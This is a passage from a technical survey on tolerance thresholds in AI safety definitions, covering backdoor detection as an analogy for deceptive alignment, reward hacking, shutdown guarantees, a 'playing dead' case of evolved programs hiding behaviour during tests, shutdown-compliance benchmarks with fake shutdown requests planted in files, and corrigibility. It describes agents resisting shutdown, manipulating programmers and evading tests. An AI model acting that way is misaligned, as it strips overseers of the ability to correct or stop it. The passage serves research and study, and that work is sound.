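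This game has no jump like the one in the prisoner's dilemma, because one policy's gain is always the other's loss. A policy with a gap of ε wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the time against any opponent. But the survey also covers games among several parties with their own goals, where a small change in ε can again allow very different behavior. For repeated games, Cai and colleagues measure ε in accumulated rather than average payoff. A player who defects in the last round then gains 2 points however long the game is, so the threshold for full cooperation stays at 2.

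### Backdoor detection below a threshold

A backdoor is a change to a program that makes it misbehave on a secret trigger while it works normally almost everywhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognize the trigger as it arrives. They define a game with four steps:

1. An attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an ordinary function f, which answers yes or no to each input. The function must come from a known class.
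2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, and the probability that it differs from f on a random input must be at most ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The defender can study the function it receives and run it on other inputs, but the attacker knows the defender's method in advance. Here ε is a probability that limits the attacker, so a smaller ε helps the defender. The defender already holds the suspicious input and only has to judge whether the function's output on it looks normal. This differs from testing random inputs, where a rare backdoor is harder to find than a common one.

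The answer depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "accept every parcel heavier than w" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label one parcel either way, but they can't accept the lighter of two parcels and reject the heavier. Rules that accept every parcel between two weights have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two parcels of different weights in all four ways, but they can't accept the lightest and heaviest of three parcels and reject the middle one.

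Without limits on computing power, the highest success rate that a defender can guarantee is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and 1/2 is what a guess achieves. As the inputs grow longer, the success rate approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/VC, so that the product VC · ε goes to zero. The threshold is therefore a matter of scale. When ε is far below 1/VC, detection is nearly certain, and once ε reaches about 1/VC the guarantee may be no better than a guess.

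The 1/VC comes from the attacker's side of the proof. Suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way. The attacker makes these d inputs equally likely, picks a labeling at random and flips the answer on the trigger, which changes 1/d of the inputs. The result is another random labeling from the same class, so the defender sees nothing unusual.

For smaller ε, the defender can use a learning algorithm to predict the function's output on the suspicious input from its outputs on a batch of random inputs, then compare the prediction with the actual output. A known algorithm errs with probability at most d/m after m − 1 examples, so larger batches give better predictions. But they are also more likely to include an input whose output the attacker changed. Christiano and colleagues therefore set m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps that chance below one in five, and take a majority vote over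 many batches.

The constants in the proof sketch bound the failure rate at about 15 · VC · ε. With a VC dimension of 10 and ε at one in 10,000, the defender succeeds at least 98.5 percent of the time. With the same VC dimension and ε = 0.01, the bound is 150 percent, which guarantees nothing. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, this method guarantees 99 percent success only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one input in 1.5 million.

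The result also depends on the order of moves. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, which has a VC dimension of 1. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, it could make f output 1 only on the trigger and f\* output 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with another random input. The two functions differ on only 2 of the 2ⁿ equally likely n-bit inputs, so for any ε of at least 2/2ⁿ, the defender could do no better than guess. In effect, the attacker would have removed an existing backdoor instead of inserting one. The definition prevents this because the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker chooses f and before it chooses f\*.

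Real defenders also have limited time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a fast detector achieves a success rate of 1 − δ whenever ε is below a bound that may depend on δ and input length. If the definition required success for every ε and δ, only trivial classes would satisfy it, even if the detector had unlimited time.

Small decision trees meet this definition when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long series, either in the original tree or in the altered one. A random input rarely reaches the end of such a series in a small tree, so the defender can detect the backdoor by counting the questions.

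For the much richer class of Boolean circuits of moderate size, the threshold gives no practical protection. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a circuit so that no fast detector does noticeably better than guessing. This holds even when the backdoor changes a single input out of 2ⁿ, far below the threshold for a defender with unlimited time, so a smaller ε can't make up for limited computing power.

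Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates while it recognizes that it is in training and stops when the signs of training are absent. Here f is a fully cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive one, and ε is how often the two differ on training inputs. They say the analogy is weakest at the trigger, which is random in their game but would come from the architecture and training of a deceptive model, so the threshold doesn't carry over directly. They are also wary of detectors based on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They put more hope in methods like the one for decision trees, which inspect how the model reaches its answer.

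### Unhackable rewards

Designers usually train an agent on a proxy reward, which stands in for what they want. In their work on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues call the proxy and the true reward hackable if there are two policies such that one earns more under the proxy but less under the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy return can never lower its true return. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies equal returns when the true reward doesn't.

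Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy and the owner's reward are unhackable, because the proxy never gives a higher score to a set of rooms that the owner likes less. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

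Now let the robot act at random, and go back to the proxy that ignores only the kitchen. Compare these two policies:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and bedroom, never the kitchen | 2 | 2 |
| Clean the attic 99 percent of the time, always the bedroom and kitchen | 1.99 | 2.99 |

The first policy has a higher proxy return, but the owner prefers the second, so the rewards are hackable. Both policies have proxy returns within 0.01 of the maximum. For a smaller ε, the second policy can skip the attic even less often, and the two rewards still rank the policies in opposite orders. Such a pair of policies exists for every ε above zero.

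Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any proxy reward is hackable. Their Corollary 2 concerns the set of all policies within ε of the best possible return. For every ε above zero, a proxy is unhackable on this set only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives them all the same return.

The proof is geometric. Each policy is a point with one coordinate for each pair of state and action, which records how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of these coordinates weighted by the rewards. A reward function is therefore a vector in the same space, and policies with equal expected returns lie on a flat surface perpendicular to it.

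If a policy has other policies close to it in every direction, two unhackable rewards must have the same sheet of equal return through that policy. Otherwise the two sheets would cross, and some policies between them would raise one reward and lower the other, so each would form a hackable pair with the original policy. When the sheets coincide, the rewards increase in either the same direction or opposite directions, and opposite directions would make them hackable. The rewards therefore agree on how to order nearby policies, and because returns are linear in the visit counts, they agree across the whole set.

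The wedge reaches the point where the sheets cross, so it contains policies however small the neighborhood is. The proof therefore works for every positive ε, since it needs only some room in every direction around some policy. The same argument covers nearly deterministic policies, which in every state choose some action with a probability of at least 99.9 percent, or any other figure below 100.

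The argument fails at ε = 0. Every policy in the set then has exactly the same proxy return, so the proxy is trivial there and no pair is hackable. This holds for any proxy, however bad, so unhackability at zero is no evidence that the proxy is good. For example, the cleaning robot's proxy gives the same return for cleaning the kitchen as for leaving it dirty, so a robot that maximizes it perfectly may do either.

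### Finite sets of policies

The proof requires a policy with other policies close to it in every direction, which a finite set does not have. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues show that unhackable pairs with different rankings exist. They gradually rotate the true reward's vector until it points the opposite way. Their proof requires a path on which the reward never becomes trivial. At some point along it, two policies that the original reward ranked differently must become tied, just before their order reverses. If the rotation stops there, the new reward has the tie but no reversals, so it is unhackable with respect to the original but ranks the policies differently.

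*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this theorem, which also needs the condition that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Suppose a robot has only three policies, which clean the kitchen never, half the time or always. Any reward either ranks them in that order, ranks them in reverse or ties all three. No reward ties only two of them, so two non-trivial rewards that rank them differently must rank them in opposite orders. The paper treats the gap as a minor oversight because designers can easily rule out such cases.

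The positive result applies to the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, except in degenerate cases, because that set is finite. It offers little assurance about agents with softmax policies, which can shift their action probabilities by any small amount. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must either prevent reward hacking by limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization, or avoid reward maximization altogether.

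### Looser definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return makes the rewards hackable, even if the agent would never come across that policy. Their example is a dishwashing robot, which is unlikely to solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, citing an experiment in which agents trained on flawed rewards hacked them in five of nine settings.

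The definition also doesn't measure how much true return can be lost. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gives 4 points for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 1 for the kitchen, while the owner still values each room at 1. The rewards are hackable because the proxy gives more points for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. But every room is worth at least as much under the proxy as it is to the owner, so a robot within ε of the best proxy return is also within ε of the best true return. Under the proxy that gives no points for the kitchen, a robot can be within 0.01 of the best proxy return and a full point below the best true return. Corollary 2 applies to both proxies.

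Skalse and colleagues suggest an approximate version to separate such cases. It would count a reversed pair of policies only if their true returns differ by more than some ε. This ε is measured in true reward, while the ε in Corollary 2 is measured in return under the reward the agent maximizes. The change would turn a result that holds only at zero into a threshold result. For the proxy that ignores the kitchen, the true returns of two reversed policies can differ by almost 1 point but no more, so the threshold is 1, the value of the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues also mention a probabilistic version that would measure how many pairs are reversed, which would require an assumption about which policies an agent is likely to encounter during training.

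Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if the policy that maximizes it falls short of the best possible true return. By this definition, the proxy with 4, 2 and 1 points is not misspecified, because the robot that maximizes it cleans all three rooms. Their method asks people to compare runs of the proxy-trained agent with runs of a reference policy, then lowers the proxy's rewards where it gave bad behavior too much reward. In their benchmarks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. This definition fits the practical aim better than comparing whole rankings of policies, but because it considers only the exact maximizer, it guarantees nothing about an agent that stops slightly short of the maximum.

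Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the comparison of rankings with a correlation. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal under a familiar pattern of behavior, which they call the base policy. In traffic control, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy achieves. If self-driving cars raise the average speed on a highway by blocking its on-ramps, the correlation no longer holds and commutes may get longer.

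This definition lets the proxy be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer this to a fixed cap on the error because, in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wildly wrong in a few states. They prove that an agent can improve on the base policy's true return if it maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for straying from the states and actions that the base policy visits. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. They tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. Agents that optimized the proxy alone got lower true returns than the base policy in all four, and agents trained with the penalty got higher returns than the base policy.

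The tolerance in this definition is the base policy, so a poor base policy makes the definition lenient. If the base policy earns 40 points and the best possible score is 100, an agent that earns 41 isn't reward hacking under the definition. Any positive correlation also qualifies, even 0.01, though the penalty would then leave little room for improvement.

Some definitions don't give the tolerance a value. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as a case in which the proxy is "much greater" than the true reward for some action in some state. Without a number, two readers can disagree about whether a given proxy qualifies. A single overrated action also meets the definition, even in a state that the agent never visits. The paper's measure of misalignment is more informative because it averages the size of the error over the states and actions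 that the policy produces.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the question from rewards to world models. A model is exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another under the model but a lower return in the real environment. The wedge argument doesn't transfer directly, because returns are linear in rewards but not in a world model's probabilities. The paper instead shows that a model is exploitable if some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other. On large sets of policies, this again implies that almost every model is exploitable unless it ranks policies exactly as the real environment does.

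A useful unexploitable world model may not exist even when the set of policies is finite. The paper therefore relaxes unexploitability with a tolerance ε and derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the agent can plan before the guarantee no longer holds.

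## Shutdown guarantees when the environment changes slightly

Developers test an agent in one environment and use it in another that is never quite the same. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna ask whether an agent that shuts down in the first environment also shuts down in the second. They focus on shutdown because an agent that is switched off has no power, so almost any power-seeking agent will avoid being shut down.

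### Shutdown within N steps

The definition begins with a set of safe states, which designers choose and the agent can't leave once it enters. These might be the states in which the agent has switched itself off, or those in which it has handed control to humans for the rest of the run. A policy is ε-optimal if its discounted return is within ε of the optimum from every state. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts.

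A larger tolerance ε makes this definition stricter, because more policies then have to shut down. In other definitions, a larger tolerance usually makes the requirement more lenient.

Suppose a delivery robot is at a depot with a parcel. At each step it can wait, which earns nothing, or deliver the parcel, which earns 100 points and takes the robot to a garage where it shuts down permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step before delivering reduces the robot's discounted return from 100 points to 99. The table shows the longest average time to shutdown among all ε-optimal policies.

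| ε (points) | Longest average time to shutdown (steps, rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 50 | 101 |
| 90 | 901 |
| 99 | 9,901 |
| 100 or more | no limit |

A robot that waits forever loses 100 points. Once ε exceeds 100, that robot counts as near-optimal, and the environment isn't safe for any N.

The limit applies to an average, but because it holds from every state, very long runs are rare. From any state, the chance of running for another 2N steps is at most one half. With N = 1,000, the chance of still running after 20,000 steps is therefore at most 1 in 1,024.

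### The distance between two environments

To say what counts as a slight change, Gunter and his coauthors use a bisimulation distance. Two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar states. "Similar" refers to the same distance, so the definition is recursive:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r′(s′, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P′(s′, a)) ]

The reward for action a in state s is r(s, a), and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state. The primes mark the second environment. W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other by moving probability between states, where the work is the amount moved times the distance d it travels.

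The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1, and c_T must be at least as large as the discount factor. With c_R = 0.01 and c_T = 0.99, a one-point difference in reward contributes 0.01 if it lasts for one step and 1 if it lasts forever.

The distance between two environments is the largest mismatch between any state in either environment and its closest counterpart in the other. The environments can have different numbers of states. If the robot's parcel is worth 98 points instead of 100, the old and new environments are 0.02 apart.

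A change that is easy to describe can still be large by this measure. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), adding one resource makes the optimal policy almost certain to enter a catastrophic region, because the resource is very valuable and can only be reached through that region. Its large reward also puts the environments with and without it far apart. Multiplying all the rewards in one environment by ten can also greatly increase the distance, even though the robot's preferences stay the same. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

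The distance also takes a lot of computation. For two environments with 1,000 states each, the worst-case formula gives on the order of 10¹⁶ operations per action, times the number of rounds needed for the desired accuracy. Doubling the number of states multiplies the work by more than 32. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives a faster method. It turns the calculation into a planning problem in which the transition probabilities are the worst that a given set allows, then solves it with a standard algorithm. In the paper's experiments, this was more efficient than the usual repeated updating. But the method still requires a list of every state and transition probability, which nobody can write down for an agent on the open internet.

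### What the theorem guarantees

In Theorem 5.7, Gunter and colleagues prove that for any (N, ε)-safe environment, there is a δ between 0 and 1 such that a new environment less than δ away is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if every unsafe state in it is more than √δ away from every safe one. Here δ is a distance, not a failure probability.

The 1 and the 2 are convenient choices. The theorem also holds with N plus any small positive amount and ε minus any small positive amount, but smaller amounts require a smaller δ.

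The robot's parcel shows why ε has to shrink. At ε = 99, every near-optimal policy in the original environment shuts down within about 9,900 steps on average. If the parcel's value falls to 98 points, a robot that waits forever loses only 98 points, so it counts as near-optimal and the guarantee fails. Setting ε to 49.5 excludes this robot, and every policy that still counts as near-optimal shuts down within about 103 steps.

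The general proof likewise translates a near-optimal policy in the new environment back to the original one by matching up the states. The translated policy may be slightly further from optimal. If the policy started within ε/2 of optimal and the environments are close enough, the translated policy is within ε, so the original guarantee applies to it.

The allowed change δ depends on the original environment and can be extremely small. Suppose the robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance of shutting down at each step, so it takes an average of N = 1,000 steps to shut down. To keep that average at 1,001 steps or less, the new environment can lower the chance only from 0.001 to about 0.000999, a difference of about 10⁻⁶. In the proof, each transition probability can change by up to √δ, so δ would have to be about 10⁻¹².

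The proof also requires δ to be less than half the smallest distance between any two states that behave differently in the original environment, so even a harmless difference can force δ to be very small. If the depot has two gates that are identical except that one gives 0.0001 fewer points for a single step, they are a millionth apart, and δ must be below half a millionth.

The guarantee covers agents that are near-optimal for a known reward function. If training has given an agent a different goal, the theorem applies only if someone can write that goal down and show that the original environment is (N, ε)-safe for it.

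The theorem doesn't cover large changes, where shutdown is less assured. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that moves into states it never visited in training. Any goal that makes shutdown the best choice there can be turned into one under which a sufficiently far-sighted agent avoids shutdown, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting.

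### Playing dead

Without the condition on unsafe states, the theorem is false. The counterexample takes three steps:

1. Start with an (N, ε)-safe environment that has one shutdown state, such as the robot's garage, where the reward is zero forever.
2. Add a fake garage. There the robot can choose an action that earns a tiny reward δ and has a probability δ of returning it to the depot, where another parcel is waiting. Otherwise it stays put.
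3. Redirect every route to the real garage so that it leads to the fake one.

Let δ be 1 in 10,000. The robot delivers its parcel, sits in the fake garage for 10,000 steps on average, then goes back to the depot and starts again. The fake garage is worth about one point, and the real one is worth nothing. The two garages are only about 0.01 apart, as are the two environments. A smaller δ brings them arbitrarily close, but the robot still never reaches the real garage.

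In this construction, no policy can reach the real garage, so the failure doesn't depend on the agent's choices. It does in a small variation where the robot can park in either of two bays. Both bays switched it off in the original environment, but only one becomes fake in the new one. The optimal policy picks the fake bay for the extra point. Because an optimal policy is ε-optimal for every positive ε, the new environment isn't (N, ε)-safe for any N or any ε, however small. But at ε = 10, a robot that picks the real bay is also near-optimal, so near-optimality alone doesn't determine which bay it will choose.

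Gunter and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the safe states to be isolated. The robot's two environments are about 0.01 apart, so the theorem would need a δ above 0.01 and a gap of more than 0.1 around the real garage. The fake garage is inside that gap. But the condition applies to the new environment, which developers know less well. They would have to show that it contains no state closely resembling shutdown, such as a long sleep from which the agent can wake itself.

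The fake garage seems close to the real one because, with discounting, an escape after 10,000 steps hardly affects the distance. A distance without discounting would separate the two garages completely, since a robot that escapes with a small probability at every step will eventually escape. But *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for systems that move at random without choosing actions, the undiscounted distance can jump when the transition probabilities change slightly. In one example, an arbitrarily small change raises the distance between two states from 0.05 to 1. Estimating the probabilities from data could therefore give a badly wrong answer. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that identifies the pairs of states for which this can happen. The discounted distance doesn't jump in this way.

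Gunter and his coauthors call the behavior "playing dead", after an experiment described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The researcher Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs evolved to recognize the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying when they appeared. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some fast copiers passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

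### Shutdown without safety

An environment can also meet the definition without being safe in any ordinary sense. Gunter and colleagues point out that if every action in every state has an extra 1/N chance of jumping to a safe state, any policy shuts down within N steps on average. Even the worst policy then qualifies, so the environment is (N, ε)-safe for every ε.

With N = 1,000, an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of shutting down at each step. It has about a 90 percent chance of finishing a harmful plan that takes 100 steps, and a 37 percent chance of still running after 1,000 steps. It can ignore every human request to stop, since the definition doesn't cover requests. How long it runs also depends on how long a step takes. A thousand steps take less than two minutes if the agent acts ten times a second, and nearly three years if it acts once a day.

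When N is large, adding this chance of random interruption changes the environment only slightly, so an environment can suddenly become (N, ε)-safe. The theorem rules out only sudden losses of safety. Someone who sees an environment pass the test should therefore check whether it passes because of the agent's behavior or because of random interruptions.

Defining safe states more narrowly can help. For example, designers could count a shutdown as safe only if it came within five minutes of deployment, or only if the agent had not first launched copies of itself elsewhere. Gunter and colleagues suggest both, but note that the second may be hard to measure.

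### A fixed policy

Near-optimality describes language models poorly, so Gunter and colleagues prove a second theorem for an agent whose policy is fixed and known. Each state combines an embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent its input, with facts about the world that the model can't observe. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can produce. The agent is safe if it eventually reaches a safe state with probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a failure probability unrelated to return.

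Language models, like other softmax policies, can rarely give an action zero probability, so the definition allows some failures. Developers can estimate the shutdown probability by running the model many times in a sandbox, without knowing any reward function.

The size of a change to the environment is now

‖δM‖ = ½ · |S| · b · ‖δS‖ + ‖δT‖

where |S| is the number of states, ‖δS‖ is the total distance that their embeddings move, and ‖δT‖ is the total change in the transition probabilities. The number b limits how fast the model's output probabilities can change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the theorem gives

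loss of shutdown probability < n · k · (1 + k) · ‖δM‖

where n is the number of safe states. The number k is 1/(1 − λ), and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. Roughly speaking, k is large when the agent can take a long time to shut down.

With one safe state and k = 100, a change of one millionth can lower the shutdown probability by at most about one percentage point. A model that failed to shut down in 0.1 percent of test runs would then fail in at most about 1.1 percent. With k = 1,000, the limit for the same change is just over 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

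Even a change of one millionth is hard to achieve. With 1,000 states and b = 1, the embeddings could move by only two billionths in total, even if nothing else changed. A language model has vastly more states, because each conversation is a separate state. The theorem also holds only for changes below a certain size, which depends on the environment and which the theorem doesn't specify.

The theorem assumes that b is finite near the states in question, and getting a number from it requires knowing b. Gunter and colleagues write that b can be computed efficiently from the network, but later work makes this look optimistic. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models under limits on how much a change in the input can change the output. They note that finding the exact maximum is computationally hard, so researchers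 use looser upper bounds. Their 145-million-parameter model predicted 21 percent of tokens correctly with a bound below 10. To match the 39.4 percent of an ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

If b were close to that size, the theorem would guarantee nothing for any measurable change. But this is an upper limit for all possible inputs, and the model's internal activity on real text stayed far below the worst case. The second theorem needs a limit only near the states the agent might encounter. That limit could be much lower, but someone would still have to prove it.

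More capable models may make the problem harder. Gunter and colleagues expect that as a model gets better at telling tests from real use, its embeddings of the two will move further apart, which increases ‖δS‖. Developers can at least measure directly whether this happens.

### How much real models vary

Recent tests show how much a fixed model's behavior can depend on its setting. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work and tested whether seven models stopped. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real programmers' sessions with a coding assistant. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator.

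The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9 percent of requests on SWE-bench and 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. With ε set at 5 percent, it would have passed on SWE-bench and failed on Terminal-Bench. Compliance also varied with the wording of the request. In the programmers' sessions, the seven models together failed to comply with 2.7 percent of plain instructions to stop, but only 0.3 percent of messages that the task had been cancelled.

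Some of the variation came from uncertainty about who had sent the request. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied when it could check the request's signature. When Biyani and colleagues ran the same tasks with no way to verify the sender, the model failed to comply 23 percent of the time.

These results suggest that changes which look modest to a developer can be far larger than the theorems allow. They don't contradict either theorem, because nobody has measured the distance between the settings, and because the tests recorded the response to a request, while both theorems concern whether the agent eventually shuts down.

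Biyani and colleagues also tested whether agents would wrongly stop for fake shutdown requests, which were hidden in files and query results that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Fable 5 stopped for one. A definition of safety that requires only a high probability of reaching shutdown would count Gemini's 26 mistakes in its favor.

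## Approximate corrigibility

An agent can satisfy the shutdown theorems above while ignoring every request to stop. A corrigible agent accepts shutdown and correction by humans without resisting or manipulating them. Researchers first defined corrigibility with no allowance for small lapses. An agent built from learned parts will always fall short of that standard, so later researchers have asked how much error it can have before humans lose control of it.

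### Five conditions on incentives

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, its programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. It maximizes a utility function U, which the programmers build from two others. U_N is their first, possibly faulty attempt to describe what they want, and U_S rewards shutting down. They want U to meet five conditions:

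1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents or successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

A requirement that a robot have no incentive to manipulate its programmers rules out even a tiny incentive. Suppose a robot's normal work is worth 100 points, shutting down on request is worth c points, and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability one half. The robot can talk them out of it, but loses 1 point by doing so. It expects 50 + c/2 points if it leaves them alone and 99 if it manipulates them, so it manipulates them whenever c is below 98. If c is too far above 100, it has a reason to provoke them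 into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues note that a value of c close to 100 may be good enough if manipulation loses the robot enough points. The smaller that loss is, the closer c must be to 100. If the loss is only 0.01 points, c must be at least 99.98.

A fixed c also becomes inaccurate, because the value of the robot's normal work changes as it acts and learns. Utility indifference corrects for this by adjusting the shutdown reward so that expected utility is always the same whether or not the button is pressed. The robot then has no incentive to influence the button, but it also won't give up any normal utility to keep its shutdown behavior intact. If it writes the control software for a crane, and a stop command would take one extra second to program, it leaves the command out. Soares and colleagues prove that it prefers any gain in normal utility, however small, to any amount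 of shutdown utility.

Indifference also violates the third condition. Suppose the robot earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It would build a device that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The robot values being shut down as highly as it expects to value carrying on. With the device, it carries on only after heads, so it values both outcomes at 10 points.

Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all five conditions. They also asked how much an agent should sacrifice to preserve its shutdown behavior. Setting no limit is a poor choice, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

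### Obedience with probability one

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a form of corrigibility by what the agent does instead of by its incentives, which makes it easier to test. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human asks for shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1. This includes requests that the human would never actually make.
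- Vigilance: with probability 1, the human asks for shutdown whenever the available information implies that carrying on is worse than stopping. The agent can violate this condition by deceiving the human.
- Caution: shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral level. This excludes an agent that has made itself indispensable.

They prove that any such policy has an expected utility of at least zero for the human. But the policy may still manipulate people about other things. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, as long as the user is better off overall.

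Carey and Everitt argue that anything weaker would not guarantee human control. If obedience or vigilance can ever fail, the failure is arbitrarily harmful under some human values.

Bounding the human's utility limits the expected loss from an agent that sometimes fails to shut down. Suppose the utility always lies between −B and B, and let δ be the probability that the agent keeps running when a vigilant human would have stopped it. Each such failure lowers utility by at most 2B compared with shutting down, so a cautious agent's expected utility is at least −2Bδ. With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is −0.02. For any B, a small enough positive δ keeps the expected loss small, but δ must shrink as B grows. Carey and Everitt leave it to future work to establish when an agent comes close enough to vigilance and caution to be safe in practice.

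### Five utilities with gaps between them

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assumes a limit B of this kind and derives a failure probability from the errors in a learned agent. Its author, Aran Nayebi, also proved the agreement bounds described earlier, and those bounds led him to look for a small set of safety goals.

His agent plays an off-switch game with a human. The agent can act at once, which disables the off-switch, propose the action and wait for the human to reply "on" or "off", or shut itself off. It can also send the human messages. Neither player sees the full state of the world. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, and the table includes weights for a worked example.

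| Utility | How the agent scores | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off | −1 or 1 | α₁ = 10 |
| Switch access | Minus the change it causes in the chance that the off-switch works | −1 to 0 | α₂ = 6 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 | α₃ = 5 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change it causes in a list of other quantities, such as access to power | −1 to 0 | α₄ = 4 |
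| Task | Usefulness to the human | −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, meaning that a higher-ranked utility always takes priority over those below it. A strictly lexicographic agent would have no tolerance for error. If a learned deference score were 0.0001 higher for a lie than for a true message, the agent would send the lie.

The weighted sum avoids this by leaving gaps. The next table assumes that B = 1 and that an agent loses the full point for low impact if it causes any side effect. It compares the best total an agent can get with each kind of failure to the worst total it can get by correcting that failure.

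| Failure | Best total with the failure | Worst total after correcting it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval or shutting itself off | −10 + 5 + 1 = −4 | 10 − 5 − 4 − 1 = 0 | 4 |
| Lying | 10 − 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 5 − 4 − 1 = 10 | 4 |
| Causing a side effect | 10 + 5 − 4 + 1 = 12 | 10 + 5 − 1 = 14 | 2 |

Even the luckiest failure scores worse than the unluckiest correction. In general, the gaps are

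Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅

where c_min is the low-impact score of the smallest possible side effect, here −1. The weight for switch access appears in none of them, because in this game waiting always leaves the switch intact.

If all three gaps are positive, an agent that maximizes the true sum never fails in any of these ways, but it may still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, every action is bad for the human, but the human approves each one, so a perfectly corrigible agent carries them out. To guarantee a benefit, he adds Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution as assumptions.

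### The single-step bound

A real agent would have a learned estimate of the sum and an imperfect planner. Nayebi uses two tolerances, both measured in points of total utility. ε_model is the largest error in the learned sum across all possible histories of the game. ε_ctrl is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible, so it measures an average shortfall rather than a worst case.

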